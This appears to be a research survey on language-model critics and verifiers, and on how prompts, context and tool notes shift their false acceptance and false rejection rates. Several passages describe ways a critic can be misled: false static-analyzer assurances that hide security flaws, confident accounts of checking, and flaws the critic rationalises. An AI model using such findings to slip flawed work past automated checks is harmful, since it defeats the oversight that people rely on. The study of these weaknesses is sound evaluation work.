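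All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They accepted at least 90.5% of the undamaged solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with a wrong answer. But on flawed solutions with a right answer, GPT-5 caught only 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The models' written reasoning showed that they often solved the problem, noted that the answers matched, and either missed the flaw or made up a justification for it. A second model sorted this reasoning into types and agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100, so the proportions of each type are rough. Sun and colleagues also found causal evidence that the final answer affects the verdict. In four open models, they replaced the internal activations produced by the right answer with those from a wrong one, and a substantial share of the verdicts flipped.

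Some of these false acceptances are disputable. In one example, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution full of invented "principles" about a collection of cars and trucks. But the solution also stated, in words, the equation that solves the problem (the number of trucks plus twice that number makes 60), so a lenient teacher might have given it full marks too.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, reports the same asymmetry more broadly, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small local errors in nearly correct solutions. They were also often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, but that comparison depends on what proportion of the checked solutions are correct. A model that solves 90% of problems and accepts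 everything would be 90% accurate at checking its own solutions, but 50% accurate on a set where half the solutions are correct.

This explanation doesn't account for critics that invent flaws, as Jin and Chen's did with working programs. It also predicts the wrong pattern when problems get harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. As the problems got harder, the critics accepted fewer correct solutions, while the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend. The paper's case studies suggest this happened because critics tended to work out their own answers, which were more often wrong on hard problems, and then rejected correct solutions that disagreed with them.

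The asymmetry can even reverse when a model must write down in advance what a correct solution has to satisfy. A solution then passes only if it meets every requirement the model thought of, so a mistaken requirement produces false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair. *VerifierBench* examined 16 model-written checking programs that rejected valid solutions. Among other faults, they banned forms of answer that the task allowed, or tool calls the user had authorized. Half of these programs had passed the model's own tests only because those tests used solutions that the faulty check allowed. The 16 were chosen because they had failed, so they don't show how common the fault is.

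Researchers can test a critic for this by comparing its false acceptance rates on three groups of incorrect solutions: those with a wrong final answer, those with a false step but a right answer, and those with a missing step. They can then show the critic the flaw in a solution it accepted and ask whether it is a flaw, mixing in sound steps as a control. If the critic classifies both the flaws and the sound steps correctly, it can judge flaws but is failing to look for them.

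### The critic and the generator make the same mistakes

A model that lacks a fact needed to solve a problem also lacks it when checking the solution, so an error that looked right to the generator also looks right to the critic.

Lu and colleagues tested this idea with 37 open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that included logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They compared how models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Among the 21 models with post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, those that solved more problems had a higher false acceptance rate on their own and their family's solutions, but a slightly lower rate on other families' solutions.

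The rise in self-verification has at least two possible causes besides shared mistakes. First, a better solver makes fewer errors, and those that remain are probably on harder problems, so its false acceptance rate is measured on a more difficult set than a weaker model's. Second, many recent models check their work as they solve. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that remains in a Qwen3 solution has usually already survived one check by the same model, so a second check is less likely to catch it.

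These causes are weaker when models judge other models in the same family, since no model is judging its own remaining errors. But strong families also contain strong generators, whose errors are harder to catch, which could partly explain the trend within families.

Lu and colleagues also used a standard text-embedding model to measure how similar two models' solutions were, for 24 pairs of models within a family and 108 across families. In both groups, critics accepted more incorrect solutions when the generator's solutions resembled their own. The trend was in the same direction when they measured similarity by the probability the critic assigned to the generator's text. This is a correlation, and models that solve problems equally well may also write similar solutions.

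Filtering by a critic helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, as expected if critics and generators make the same mistakes. A critic can check a Sudoku or logic puzzle answer against the rules without solving the puzzle, whereas checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

Shared mistakes can't explain why critics accept other models' errors, or the flaws that Sun and colleagues planted in problems the critics could solve. Shared mistakes are best seen as an extra source of false acceptance when a model judges work like its own. Jin and colleagues' adjusted estimate on medical images is the clearest evidence of this effect.

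A user can test whether a critic shares a model's mistakes by having it and at least one unrelated critic judge incorrect solutions from the critic itself, a related model and a model from another family. If both critics miss more of the errors in the first critic's own solutions than in the others, those errors are subtle. If only the first critic does, it shares the mistakes.

### A stronger generator writes errors that are harder to catch

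Zhou and colleagues tested the critic that, in Gupta and Joshi's survey, missed more errors as the generator got stronger. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to mathematics problems and 17% of those in Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all of the 15 critics they tested showed the same pattern in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and critic, on 4,444 problems. Each generator attempted every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues compared the shares of errors caught on problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once, using one incorrect solution per problem from each generator. This kept the strongest generators from being judged only on the hardest problems, so the difference comes from the solutions and not from the choice of problems.

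Case studies suggest why critics accept wrong solutions from strong generators. A strong generator that makes an early mistake, such as missing a case, tends to carry it through consistently, so the rest of the solution fits together, whereas a weak generator contradicts itself, and the critic can spot the contradiction without finding the original mistake.

Part of the effect may come from wrong answer keys. If the key for a problem is wrong, every correct solution counts as incorrect, and the selection rule would keep that problem in the comparison. A strong generator would solve it correctly more often, and a critic that accepted those solutions would appear to make false acceptances. Wrong keys could account for a 51-point fall only if they were common in the selected problems.

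In Zhou and colleagues' results, a stronger generator predicts more false acceptance, and a stronger critic doesn't reliably offset this. People often describe the explanation differently, as a generator that is stronger than its critic. Qwen2.5-72B is a much better solver than Llama-3.1-8B but missed 32% of Llama's errors. On reasoning problems in ordinary language, GPT-4o caught fewer of Qwen2.5-72B's errors than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, even though the smaller model is from the same family as the generator. GPT-4o was slightly better overall because it accepted more correct solutions.

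Filtering with GPT-4o as the critic reduced the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering helped little with the strongest generators. If a team upgrades its generator but keeps its critic, the critic's false acceptance rate will probably rise.

False acceptance doesn't require a strong generator, because Sun and colleagues observed it on solutions with trivial flaws, in problems that the critics found easy. Generator strength also explains little about false rejection, which was slightly lower with stronger generators. A user can measure the effect of generator strength by testing the critic on errors that a weak, a medium and a strong generator make on the same problems. If false acceptance rises steeply with generator strength, the rate from an old test set will not hold for a new generator.

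### Training rewards agreement

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people may rate a response more highly when it agrees with them. A critic built from such an assistant might inherit a tendency to agree and so approve whatever it reads.

A direct test would train two copies of one base model, only one of them on feedback that favors agreement, and compare their false acceptance and false rejection rates on the same solutions. The nearest result is Lu and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised the false acceptance rate and lowered the false rejection rate when the models judged their own solutions. But the post-training that mattered most rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback that favors agreement. Post-training also made the models better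 at checking solutions from other model families, whereas a general habit of agreeing should raise acceptance whoever wrote the solution.

Other findings count against a strong version of this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both trained as assistants, leaned toward rejection when judging programs. Chen and colleagues gave critics recommendations that broke a requirement, along with a false account of having checked that requirement. An agreeable critic should have accepted more of these errors, but the critics still caught essentially all of them. In most tests, critics also aren't told whose solution they are judging, so they have nobody to agree with. Agreement may matter more when users ask about work they present as their own.

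Sun and colleagues suggest a different role for training. Developers reward reasoning models for right answers, whether or not the steps are valid, so the models may learn to confirm answers instead of checking arguments. This explanation fits the models' behavior, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it by varying the training. They also found similar failures in process reward models, which developers train to judge individual steps, so the reward for right answers can't be the whole cause.

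Researchers can test for agreement by giving the critic the same solutions with different statements about their origin, such as "I wrote this and I'm confident it is right" and "another model wrote this". If the first wording raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect solutions, the critic is responding to the claim, and its criterion c will rise while its d' stays about the same.

### The critic accepts when it cannot decide

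Thakur and colleagues proposed a simple model of leniency in 2024. With probability P_c, the critic applies the intended standard and gives the right verdict. Otherwise it accepts with probability P₊, whatever the solution. This gives

false acceptance rate = (1 − P_c) P₊

false rejection rate = (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊)

Adding the two equations shows that P_c is Youden's index, or 1 minus the sum of the error rates. P₊ is the false acceptance rate divided by that sum. If P₊ is above 0.5, the critic leans toward accepting. The table gives Thakur and colleagues' estimates of P_c and P₊ for eight judges of trivia answers, and the error rates the equations imply. All the models are now old.

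| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Implied false acceptance | Implied false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |

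Seven of the eight judges lean toward accepting. Thakur and colleagues also report that the best judges made more false rejections than false acceptances in raw counts. Both findings can hold if most of the answers were correct. About 69% would have to be correct for GPT-4 Turbo, and about 90% for Llama 3 70B. The second figure seems high for a set that includes answers from small base models, so the simple model probably doesn't fit every judge well.

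The model's bigger weakness as an explanation is that it estimates two unknowns from two error rates, so it will fit almost any critic and can't show that the critic really falls back on a default. The estimates for GPT-5 on olympiad steps (P_c = 0.73, P₊ = 0.79) and GPT-4o on HumanEval programs (P_c = 0.71, P₊ = 0.08) describe opposite leans but don't explain them.

P_c is also an unreliable measure of ability. The invented critic with a d' of 1.90 has a P_c of 0.55 with a criterion of 0.70 and a P_c of 0.66 with a criterion of 0, although its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones is the same. Later work therefore uses d' and c, but even these can be hard to separate in practice. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* ran 168,000 trials on three models and found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both sensitivity and lean.

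The reasons critics give are better evidence of a default, and in one study critics rejected when they were undecided. Chen and colleagues asked five models to audit restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements. Each incorrect recommendation broke one requirement, and a displayed customer review always revealed the problem. When the recommendation did not explain how the assistant chose it, and the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the critics caught 99% of the incorrect recommendations but rejected 39% of the correct ones (d' = 2.42, c = −0.94).

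The researchers then classified the reasons for 592 false rejections, including those from versions with longer accounts. In about 60% of them, the critic's reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. When the reviews named the restaurant, that reason disappeared, and in about half of the remaining false rejections, the critic treated "not proven" as "wrong" because no review positively confirmed a requirement. The critics' instructions may have encouraged this by describing them as independent quality-control reviewers and warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong. In Sun and colleagues' study, by contrast, critics sometimes noticed something odd in a solution and then found reasons to dismiss it. How critics respond to uncertainty therefore depends on the task, and they don't always accept by default.

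A user can test whether a critic accepts by default when it is unsure by adding a third verdict, "cannot determine", and then asking the critic to accept or reject the solutions that received it. If it accepts most of them, correct or not, it has a default toward acceptance. If it accepts mostly the correct ones, it had more evidence than its "cannot determine" verdicts suggested.

### The test sets favor false acceptance

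The last explanation is that the lean toward false acceptance comes from how researchers design their studies. Lenient prompts, natural errors and strong generators should all raise false acceptance. A study with all three could find far more false acceptance than false rejection, and a study with none could find the opposite.

Each feature can change the error rates, but none of them predicts the direction by itself:

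- Pandit and colleagues' strict instructions still left every prompted critic leaning toward acceptance on single steps. Jin and Chen's plain yes-or-no question produced mostly false rejections.
- The critics of chip designs in *RTLReviewBench* rejected correct designs far more often than they missed natural bugs. Sun and colleagues planted their flaws, and all nine of their critics accepted flawed solutions with right answers more often than they rejected sound ones.
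- Most of the errors in ProofGrid were natural, yet DeepSeek-V3 leaned heavily toward rejection.

The source of the errors can't explain a high false rejection rate, which depends only on the correct solutions. In the studies with many false rejections, the correct work seems to have been hard for the critic to confirm. The programs came with short requirements that allow more than one reading, the formal proofs used an unfamiliar notation, and the restaurant reviews didn't name the restaurant. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the hard problems had the same effect. The mathematics test sets that show false acceptance mostly combine correct solutions that look familiar with errors that are hard to see. The false rejection rate therefore depends on how easily a critic can confirm the correct solutions, and the false acceptance rate depends on how visible the flaws are in the incorrect ones. This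 is an interpretation of studies that differ in many other ways, and none of them varied both properties together.

Sun and colleagues' results show how much the choice of incorrect solutions can change the balance between false acceptance and false rejection for a single critic. GPT-5 accepted at most 2.6% of the solutions with a wrong answer and 48.4% of the flawed solutions with a right answer, and it rejected at most 9.5% of the sound solutions. If all the incorrect solutions in a test set had wrong answers, both error rates would be low, and either could be the higher one. If about a fifth of them had right answers, GPT-5's false acceptance rate would certainly be higher than its false rejection rate. If all of them did, GPT-5 would look very lenient.

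Counting critics also overstates the evidence behind "most reports". The 23 critics that judged olympiad steps, the 11 that judged university proofs and the 14 that judged feedback on student programs all lean toward acceptance. But the peculiarities of a set of solutions affect every critic that judges them, so these 48 results are closer to three independent observations than to 48. Studies of critics that apply marking checklists add some support. Gupta and Joshi report one in which a weak critic, measured against a panel of stronger models, had 10.3% false acceptance and 6.8% false rejection on medical checklists, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones.

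Critics generally seem to miss subtle errors, omissions and flawed arguments that reach the right answer, and they miss more of them when the generator is strong. This leads to more false acceptance than false rejection when correct solutions are also easy to confirm. That is common in mathematics but much less common when judging code against a short description, so it isn't safe to assume that critics will be lenient on a new task.

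A user can separate the two influences by changing one half of the test set at a time. If the user replaces only the incorrect solutions, using ones from a different source, the false rejection rate should stay the same apart from random variation. Any change in the gap between the two error rates then comes from how visible the errors are. The user can then restore the original incorrect solutions and replace the correct ones, for example with solutions that use an unusual but valid method. If the false rejection rate jumps, the critic was accepting the original correct solutions partly because they looked familiar.

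## How the prompt and the accompanying material shift the balance

A critic's mix of false acceptances and false rejections on the same solutions can change with the question it is asked, the form of its reply, the marking standard, and any notes or earlier messages in its context. Changing any of these can shift the critic's bias toward accepting or rejecting (the criterion c), its ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones (the sensitivity d'), or both.

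Comparing both error rates between prompts usually shows whether sensitivity (d') or the criterion has changed. If both rates fall, d' has risen, and if both rise, d' has fallen. If one falls and the other rises, the criterion has moved, and calculating d' for each prompt shows whether sensitivity changed too.

### Asking for an explanation or a fix

Jin and Chen gave five models the same correct and buggy programs with three different prompts. The shortest allowed only a yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. The table shows GPT-4o's results on MBPP, where the published rates imply 513 correct and 513 buggy programs.

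| Prompt | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 19 | 184 | 2.14 | −0.71 |
| Verdict and explanation | 0 | 380 | 2.45 | −1.87 |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | about 0 | 451 | 1.93 | −2.13 |

Some counts are zero, so the table uses the log-linear correction throughout, which changes 0 of 513 to 0.5 of 514. The last row assumes exactly zero false acceptances.

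The criterion moved toward rejection by more than one standard deviation. The apparent gain in d' from asking for an explanation depends on the correction for having no false acceptances. If GPT-4o had accepted one buggy program with that prompt, d' would have been 2.11, slightly below its value with the plain prompt. Asking for an explanation prevented 19 false acceptances and caused 196 more false rejections. Asking for a fix as well caused another 71 false rejections and prevented no false acceptances, because none remained.

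All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o's explanations and fixes can't have informed its verdicts. The request for them must have changed the verdicts, perhaps because asking for an explanation and a fix implies that something needs fixing.

The longest prompt raised the false rejection rate in all 15 combinations of model and test set, by 4 to 52 points. The explanation alone had less consistent effects. It barely changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rates, but it made Mistral Small 3.1 more lenient. On HumanEval, Mistral's false acceptance rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its false rejection rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%. Its c rose from −0.57 to −0.28, and its d' fell from 1.86 to 1.55.

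Llama 3.1 8B is an exception on QuixBugs. Asking for an explanation cut its false acceptance rate from 27.5% to 5.0% but raised its false rejection rate from 52.5% to 87.5%. Its d' stayed at about 0.5, so it could hardly tell correct programs from buggy ones. With the fix added, false acceptance rose to 30.0% and false rejection fell only to 77.5%, so Llama rejected more of the correct programs (31 of 40) than of the buggy ones (28 of 40).

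Jin and Chen also used the fixes to check the rejections. When a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, they ran both versions on tests and generally overturned the rejection if the original passed. Averaged over the five models, this cut false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptance rose by at most 2.5 points for any model. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which a correct program should pass, so part of the gain follows from the design.

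### A repair earlier in the conversation

A repair the critic has already finished can have the opposite effect. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested three open models on ProcessBench, a set of step-by-step mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error. Before each solution, they inserted a completed exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a different solution. The wording of the question about the new solution stayed exactly the same.

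False rejection fell in all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with an equally long exchange on another subject. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on incorrect solutions, the criterion moved toward acceptance in all 15 combinations. They found no reliable change in d', but their test for d' was only half as sensitive as their test for the criterion.

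In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models, the earlier exchange lowered false rejection by 3.6 points. A strongly worded instruction to be lenient lowered it by only 1.8 points, a drop that may have been due to chance. A prompt's instructions may therefore be a weaker control than the material around them. The shift was probably helpful here, since 41 of the 50 false rejections that Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined by hand were plain mistakes. Other models may shift less, because they chose these three for responding to changes in framing and dropped two that did not.

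### Accounts of checking shown beside the answer

In a September 2026 audit of restaurant recommendations, covering 19 tasks, five models and 4,551 judgments, Chen and colleagues varied only the account of checking shown beside the recommendation and whether each customer review named its restaurant. The account had four levels. The first was no account, the second was a four-step summary, and the third went through every requirement, with a claim that each had been verified. The fourth added a claim that one particular requirement had been re-examined. For incorrect recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet.

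The critics caught between 99.3% and 100% of the incorrect recommendations at every level, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose.

| Critic | Reviews unlabeled, no account → fullest | Reviews labeled, no account → fullest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear change |

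Labeling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds, because the critics could tell which restaurant a complaint was about. Even with the labels, the three open models rejected more correct recommendations when given a fuller account.

The length of the account doesn't explain the effect. Most of the rise came between the four-step summary and the requirement-by-requirement version, and Qwen3-Next rejected slightly fewer correct recommendations with the longest account (96%) than with the one before it (98%).

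Chen and colleagues conclude that the account shifts the criterion but not sensitivity. Pooled over the five models, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while d' went from 2.42 to 2.68. The data can't show whether this holds for Qwen3-Next, the most susceptible model. Its published c values are consistent with catching all 57 errors both with no account and with the fullest one. On the same calculation, its d' falls from 2.19 to 0.67, because its false rejections rose while its catch rate was already at its maximum. But a pure criterion shift would give the same data, since it would have raised the share of errors caught only from about 99% to nearly 100%. When a critic catches every error, the test set is too easy to show whether its criterion changed or its sensitivity fell.

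The critics in the audit always saw a review that revealed the problem, so the audit shows only that a confident account did not make them ignore evidence they had been given. It doesn't test whether such an account could hide an error that a critic would have to find on its own. The evidence also comes from only 19 tasks on one subject, and the two models whose judgments barely changed have the same developer.

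### Notes from another tool

Claims about the solution itself can raise false acceptance when the critic doesn't check them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that audit C and C++ functions for security flaws using notes from a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it. They paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version and built their own analyzer so that they knew which notes were true. A false assurance was a note that the vulnerable version had a safety check it actually lacked, and a false alarm was a note that the repaired version lacked a check it actually had.

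With true notes, deepseek-chat missed 25% of the vulnerable functions, but with false assurances about the same operations it missed 36%. False rejections fell from 33% of the repaired functions with true notes to 21% with false alarms. A false alarm seems to direct the model to the operation in question, where it finds the check and clears the function, while a false assurance seems to direct it elsewhere.

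Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered the detection of vulnerable functions in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations. But the effect of false assurances varied between samples. On a later set of 300 pairs, deepseek-chat's detection rate fell by only 6 points, which could have been chance.

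Each kind of false note appeared with only one version of the function, so these results don't provide a d' and c for each kind. Liu and Gao instead measured how far each kind moved verdicts toward its own claim, compared with true notes. In the seven additional models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points toward "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". If the notes had only changed how willing the models were to flag code, the two shifts should have been equal.

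Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms in its written answers but only 28% of the false assurances. To find out whether it could recognize the false assurances, Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code and quote the deciding line. It then refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Most of the difference in the audits therefore seems to come from whether the model checks a claim. When checking, however, the model also wrongly refuted 45% of the analyzer's true warnings and 2% of its true assurances.

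Putting the instruction to check inside the audit prompt did not work reliably. Rewording each assurance as "to verify: the tool reports" raised the detection of vulnerable functions under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. Printing the source line that contradicted the false assurance didn't help.

The separate check did better. When Liu and Gao added a list of the refuted claims to the audit prompt, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% on the 300 later pairs, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could have been chance.

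A faulty record can also make critics more lenient, and a warning about it can undo the effect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that check whether documents are current. A record with a gap made them miss faults they had caught from the texts alone. When told that the record was incomplete or might be unreliable, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had missed, and Claude caught seven of its eight. But all three judges' false alarms also rose back to about their level without the record. A fourth judge, Gemma, caught at most 5 of 24 faults whatever the warning said. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so small effects would not show.

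### Rubrics and instructions about errors

A rubric sets out what a solution must contain, or how many marks each part earns. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that explicit criteria made critics more accurate. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether false acceptances or false rejections fell, and a rubric can change how lenient a critic is as well as how well it tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. Ospanov and colleagues' graders, for example, marked olympiad proofs too generously when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and mostly too harshly without them.

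The wording of the standard can have a large effect on both error rates. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares three published prompts on human-graded olympiad proofs. One gives few instructions, one requires a strict step-by-step evaluation, and one uses a seven-point rubric. The step-by-step prompt brought false acceptance close to zero for most models but also made them reject many correct proofs. The balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort fell by 27.3 points, so the sum of its two error rates rose by about 55 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working one step at a time may miss the parts of a proof that resolve an apparent gap.

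Telling a critic which errors to expect can make it worse at distinguishing flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* used a language-model judge to find flaws in chains of reasoning. When the prompt also told the judge to look for missing premises, it caught 11 percentage points more of them, but its false rejection rate on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and it got worse at spotting contradictions and fabrications. Its d' for missing premises fell if it had originally caught between about 3% and 86% of them. Such a hint also requires the user to know what kind of error to look for, and users often rely on the critic to find that out.

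Requiring closer attention to the evidence can raise false rejection too. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked whether a cited page supported a legal claim. A prompt that required them to base their judgment on the page caught more bad citations but also raised false alarms by 1.0 to 24.7 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the most, and Claude Opus 4.6 the least.

Naik and colleagues tried a prompt called "Extreme Skeptic", which makes "incorrect" the default verdict and tells the critic to reject a proof if it has any doubt. On the full set of proofs, gpt-oss-120b accepted fewer flawed proofs with this prompt than with more lenient prompts, but it also rejected more correct proofs. Even with the skeptical prompt, it identified the right error in only 108 of 140 flawed proofs. A strict prompt can lead a critic to reject a flawed proof without finding the error.

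### Finding the error before deciding

Another approach is to make the critic search for an error and describe it before giving a verdict. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts tells the critic to read the proof from the beginning and stop at the first step that fails. Another tells it to try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs specific changes. The repair prompt makes use of a common failure, in which a critic fills a gap in the proof without mentioning it and then accepts the proof. Jin and Chen also asked for repairs, but only after the verdict, so the repairs could not affect it.

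Neither study ran the same prompt with the order reversed, so they cannot show how much the order matters. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which analyzing the code before deciding worked better than a simple prompt. They also suggest requiring a critic to quote the requirement the code violates and give an input on which the code fails, but they did not test this.

Writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the reasoning decides the verdict. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found cases in which Qwen3-8B repeated a wrong calculation without redoing it, or treated a matter of style as an error, apparently to justify a verdict it had already formed. They could make the model stricter or more lenient by changing its internal activations just before it assessed each step. When they applied the same change to every solution, the model either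 caught more errors but rejected more correct solutions, or accepted more correct solutions but missed more errors. To improve both together, they had to predict whether each solution was correct and adjust the model differently for each prediction. This requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of commercial models don't have.

### How far better prompts can take a small model

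Naik and colleagues' April 2026 results are the best evidence here that prompts can raise sensitivity and not just move the criterion. With ordinary prompts, their open models trailed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at most about 10 points in balanced accuracy. Nearly all of the gap came from false acceptance, which was 13.3 points higher on average for the small models, while false rejection was only 1.1 points higher.

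To test whether the small models could find the errors they had missed, Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts for gpt-oss-120b. It produced 12 prompts, each with a different way to look for errors, such as testing every lemma on small examples or checking that each "therefore" follows. With at least one of the 12, the model found the known error in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had identified the known errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand.

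The prompts were too strict to use on their own, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3%. Merging all 12 into one long prompt did no better than the ordinary prompt. Running a revised set of eight prompts separately and combining the results by vote raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and lowered both error rates, so d' rose. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b ended with 14% false acceptance and 14% false rejection, which gives a d' of 2.16 and a c of 0. Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

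Those 14% rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the 1,000 proofs include 200 that the researchers used to tune the prompts. The frontier models also had only one prompt and one call per verdict, while the small models had 12 calls. The small models have therefore caught up with frontier models that were given ordinary prompts, and better prompts may improve the frontier models too.

### Testing a change to the prompt

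The following procedure compares an existing prompt with a changed one.

1. Choose a test set that contains both correct and incorrect solutions, and run the existing prompt on it at least twice. The difference between the runs shows how much the rates vary when nothing has changed, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jin and Chen's study was as much as ten points.
2. Change one element. If the change adds material to the context, also test neutral material of the same length, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri did. Otherwise an effect of the extra text could look like an effect of its content.
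3. Run both prompts on the same solutions and count the verdicts that changed, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. When Liu and Gao replaced true notes with false assurances, deepseek-chat stopped catching ten vulnerable functions and started catching one. If the notes made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen only about 1.2% of the time.
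4. Calculate d' and c for each prompt, using the same correction for zero counts. Recalculate d' with one more error in any cell that has none. If the conclusion changes, add harder solutions to the test set before deciding whether sensitivity has moved.
5. Repeat the comparison with a few rewordings of both prompts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that the part of the earlier exchange that seemed to matter most at one wording was not the one that held up most often across all five.
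6. After choosing a prompt, measure its error rates again on solutions that played no part in the choice. Liu and Gao's reworded assurances looked like an 18-point improvement until they tried them on new functions.

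## Setting a threshold and calibrating the verdict

Rewording a prompt moves a critic's criterion by an amount that is hard to predict. A numerical score gives finer control. If the critic scores each solution instead of answering yes or no, the user can accept every solution that scores at or above a chosen threshold, and can change the threshold later without rerunning the critic.

### Where a score can come from

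The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained models to judge in one word whether an answer was correct, then ranked solutions by this probability. The model computes it while producing the verdict, but users can see it only if the developer exposes token probabilities, the model's probabilities for each possible next word or word fragment. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic did not expose them for its Claude models, and OpenAI did not expose them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

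Even when users can see these probabilities, the values are often close to 1. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis of whether evidence supported a claim and then give a verdict in a fixed format. On three public test sets, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. This is probably because the written analysis already implies the verdict, so the verdict gets a probability near 1 however doubtful the analysis was. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 would therefore produce almost the same verdicts.

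The remaining differences between scores can also be misleading, because wrong verdicts sometimes score higher than right ones. Qi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and three Qwen3.5 models got 32% to 49%, so they were, if anything, more confident when wrong. But GPT-4.1-mini reached 91% on one of the company's own checks, so a verdict's probability is worth testing before ruling it out.

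The probability of "Yes" also depends on any general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No". Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether a tool was worth using, then reversed the question so that "No" meant using it. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance to use the tool was a preference for the word "No". A user can check a critic the same way, by asking both whether a solution is correct and whether it contains an error.

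A second kind of score uses more of the model's probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-level scale and averaged the levels, weighting each by its probability. If a critic gives a 60% chance to level 20, 30% to level 19 and 10% to level 10, the score is 18.7, whereas an ordinary judge would report 20.

Whole-number marks produce many ties, so a user setting a threshold can only accept or reject large groups of solutions together. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of attempts at command-line tasks with one evaluation each, whole-number marks tied 26.7% of the time and averaged scores never tied. Increasing the number of levels from one to 20 raised the share of pairs that the critic ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

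Kwok and colleagues measured how well the finer scores separate good attempts from bad ones. They call these scores better calibrated, but calibration is a different property. They showed the critic two attempts side by side, so their results do not establish that a fixed threshold would work on single solutions. Their standard setup uses eight repeats and three criteria, or 24 evaluations per pair. It also needs token probabilities, although they describe a workaround that passes a closed model's reasoning to an open model.

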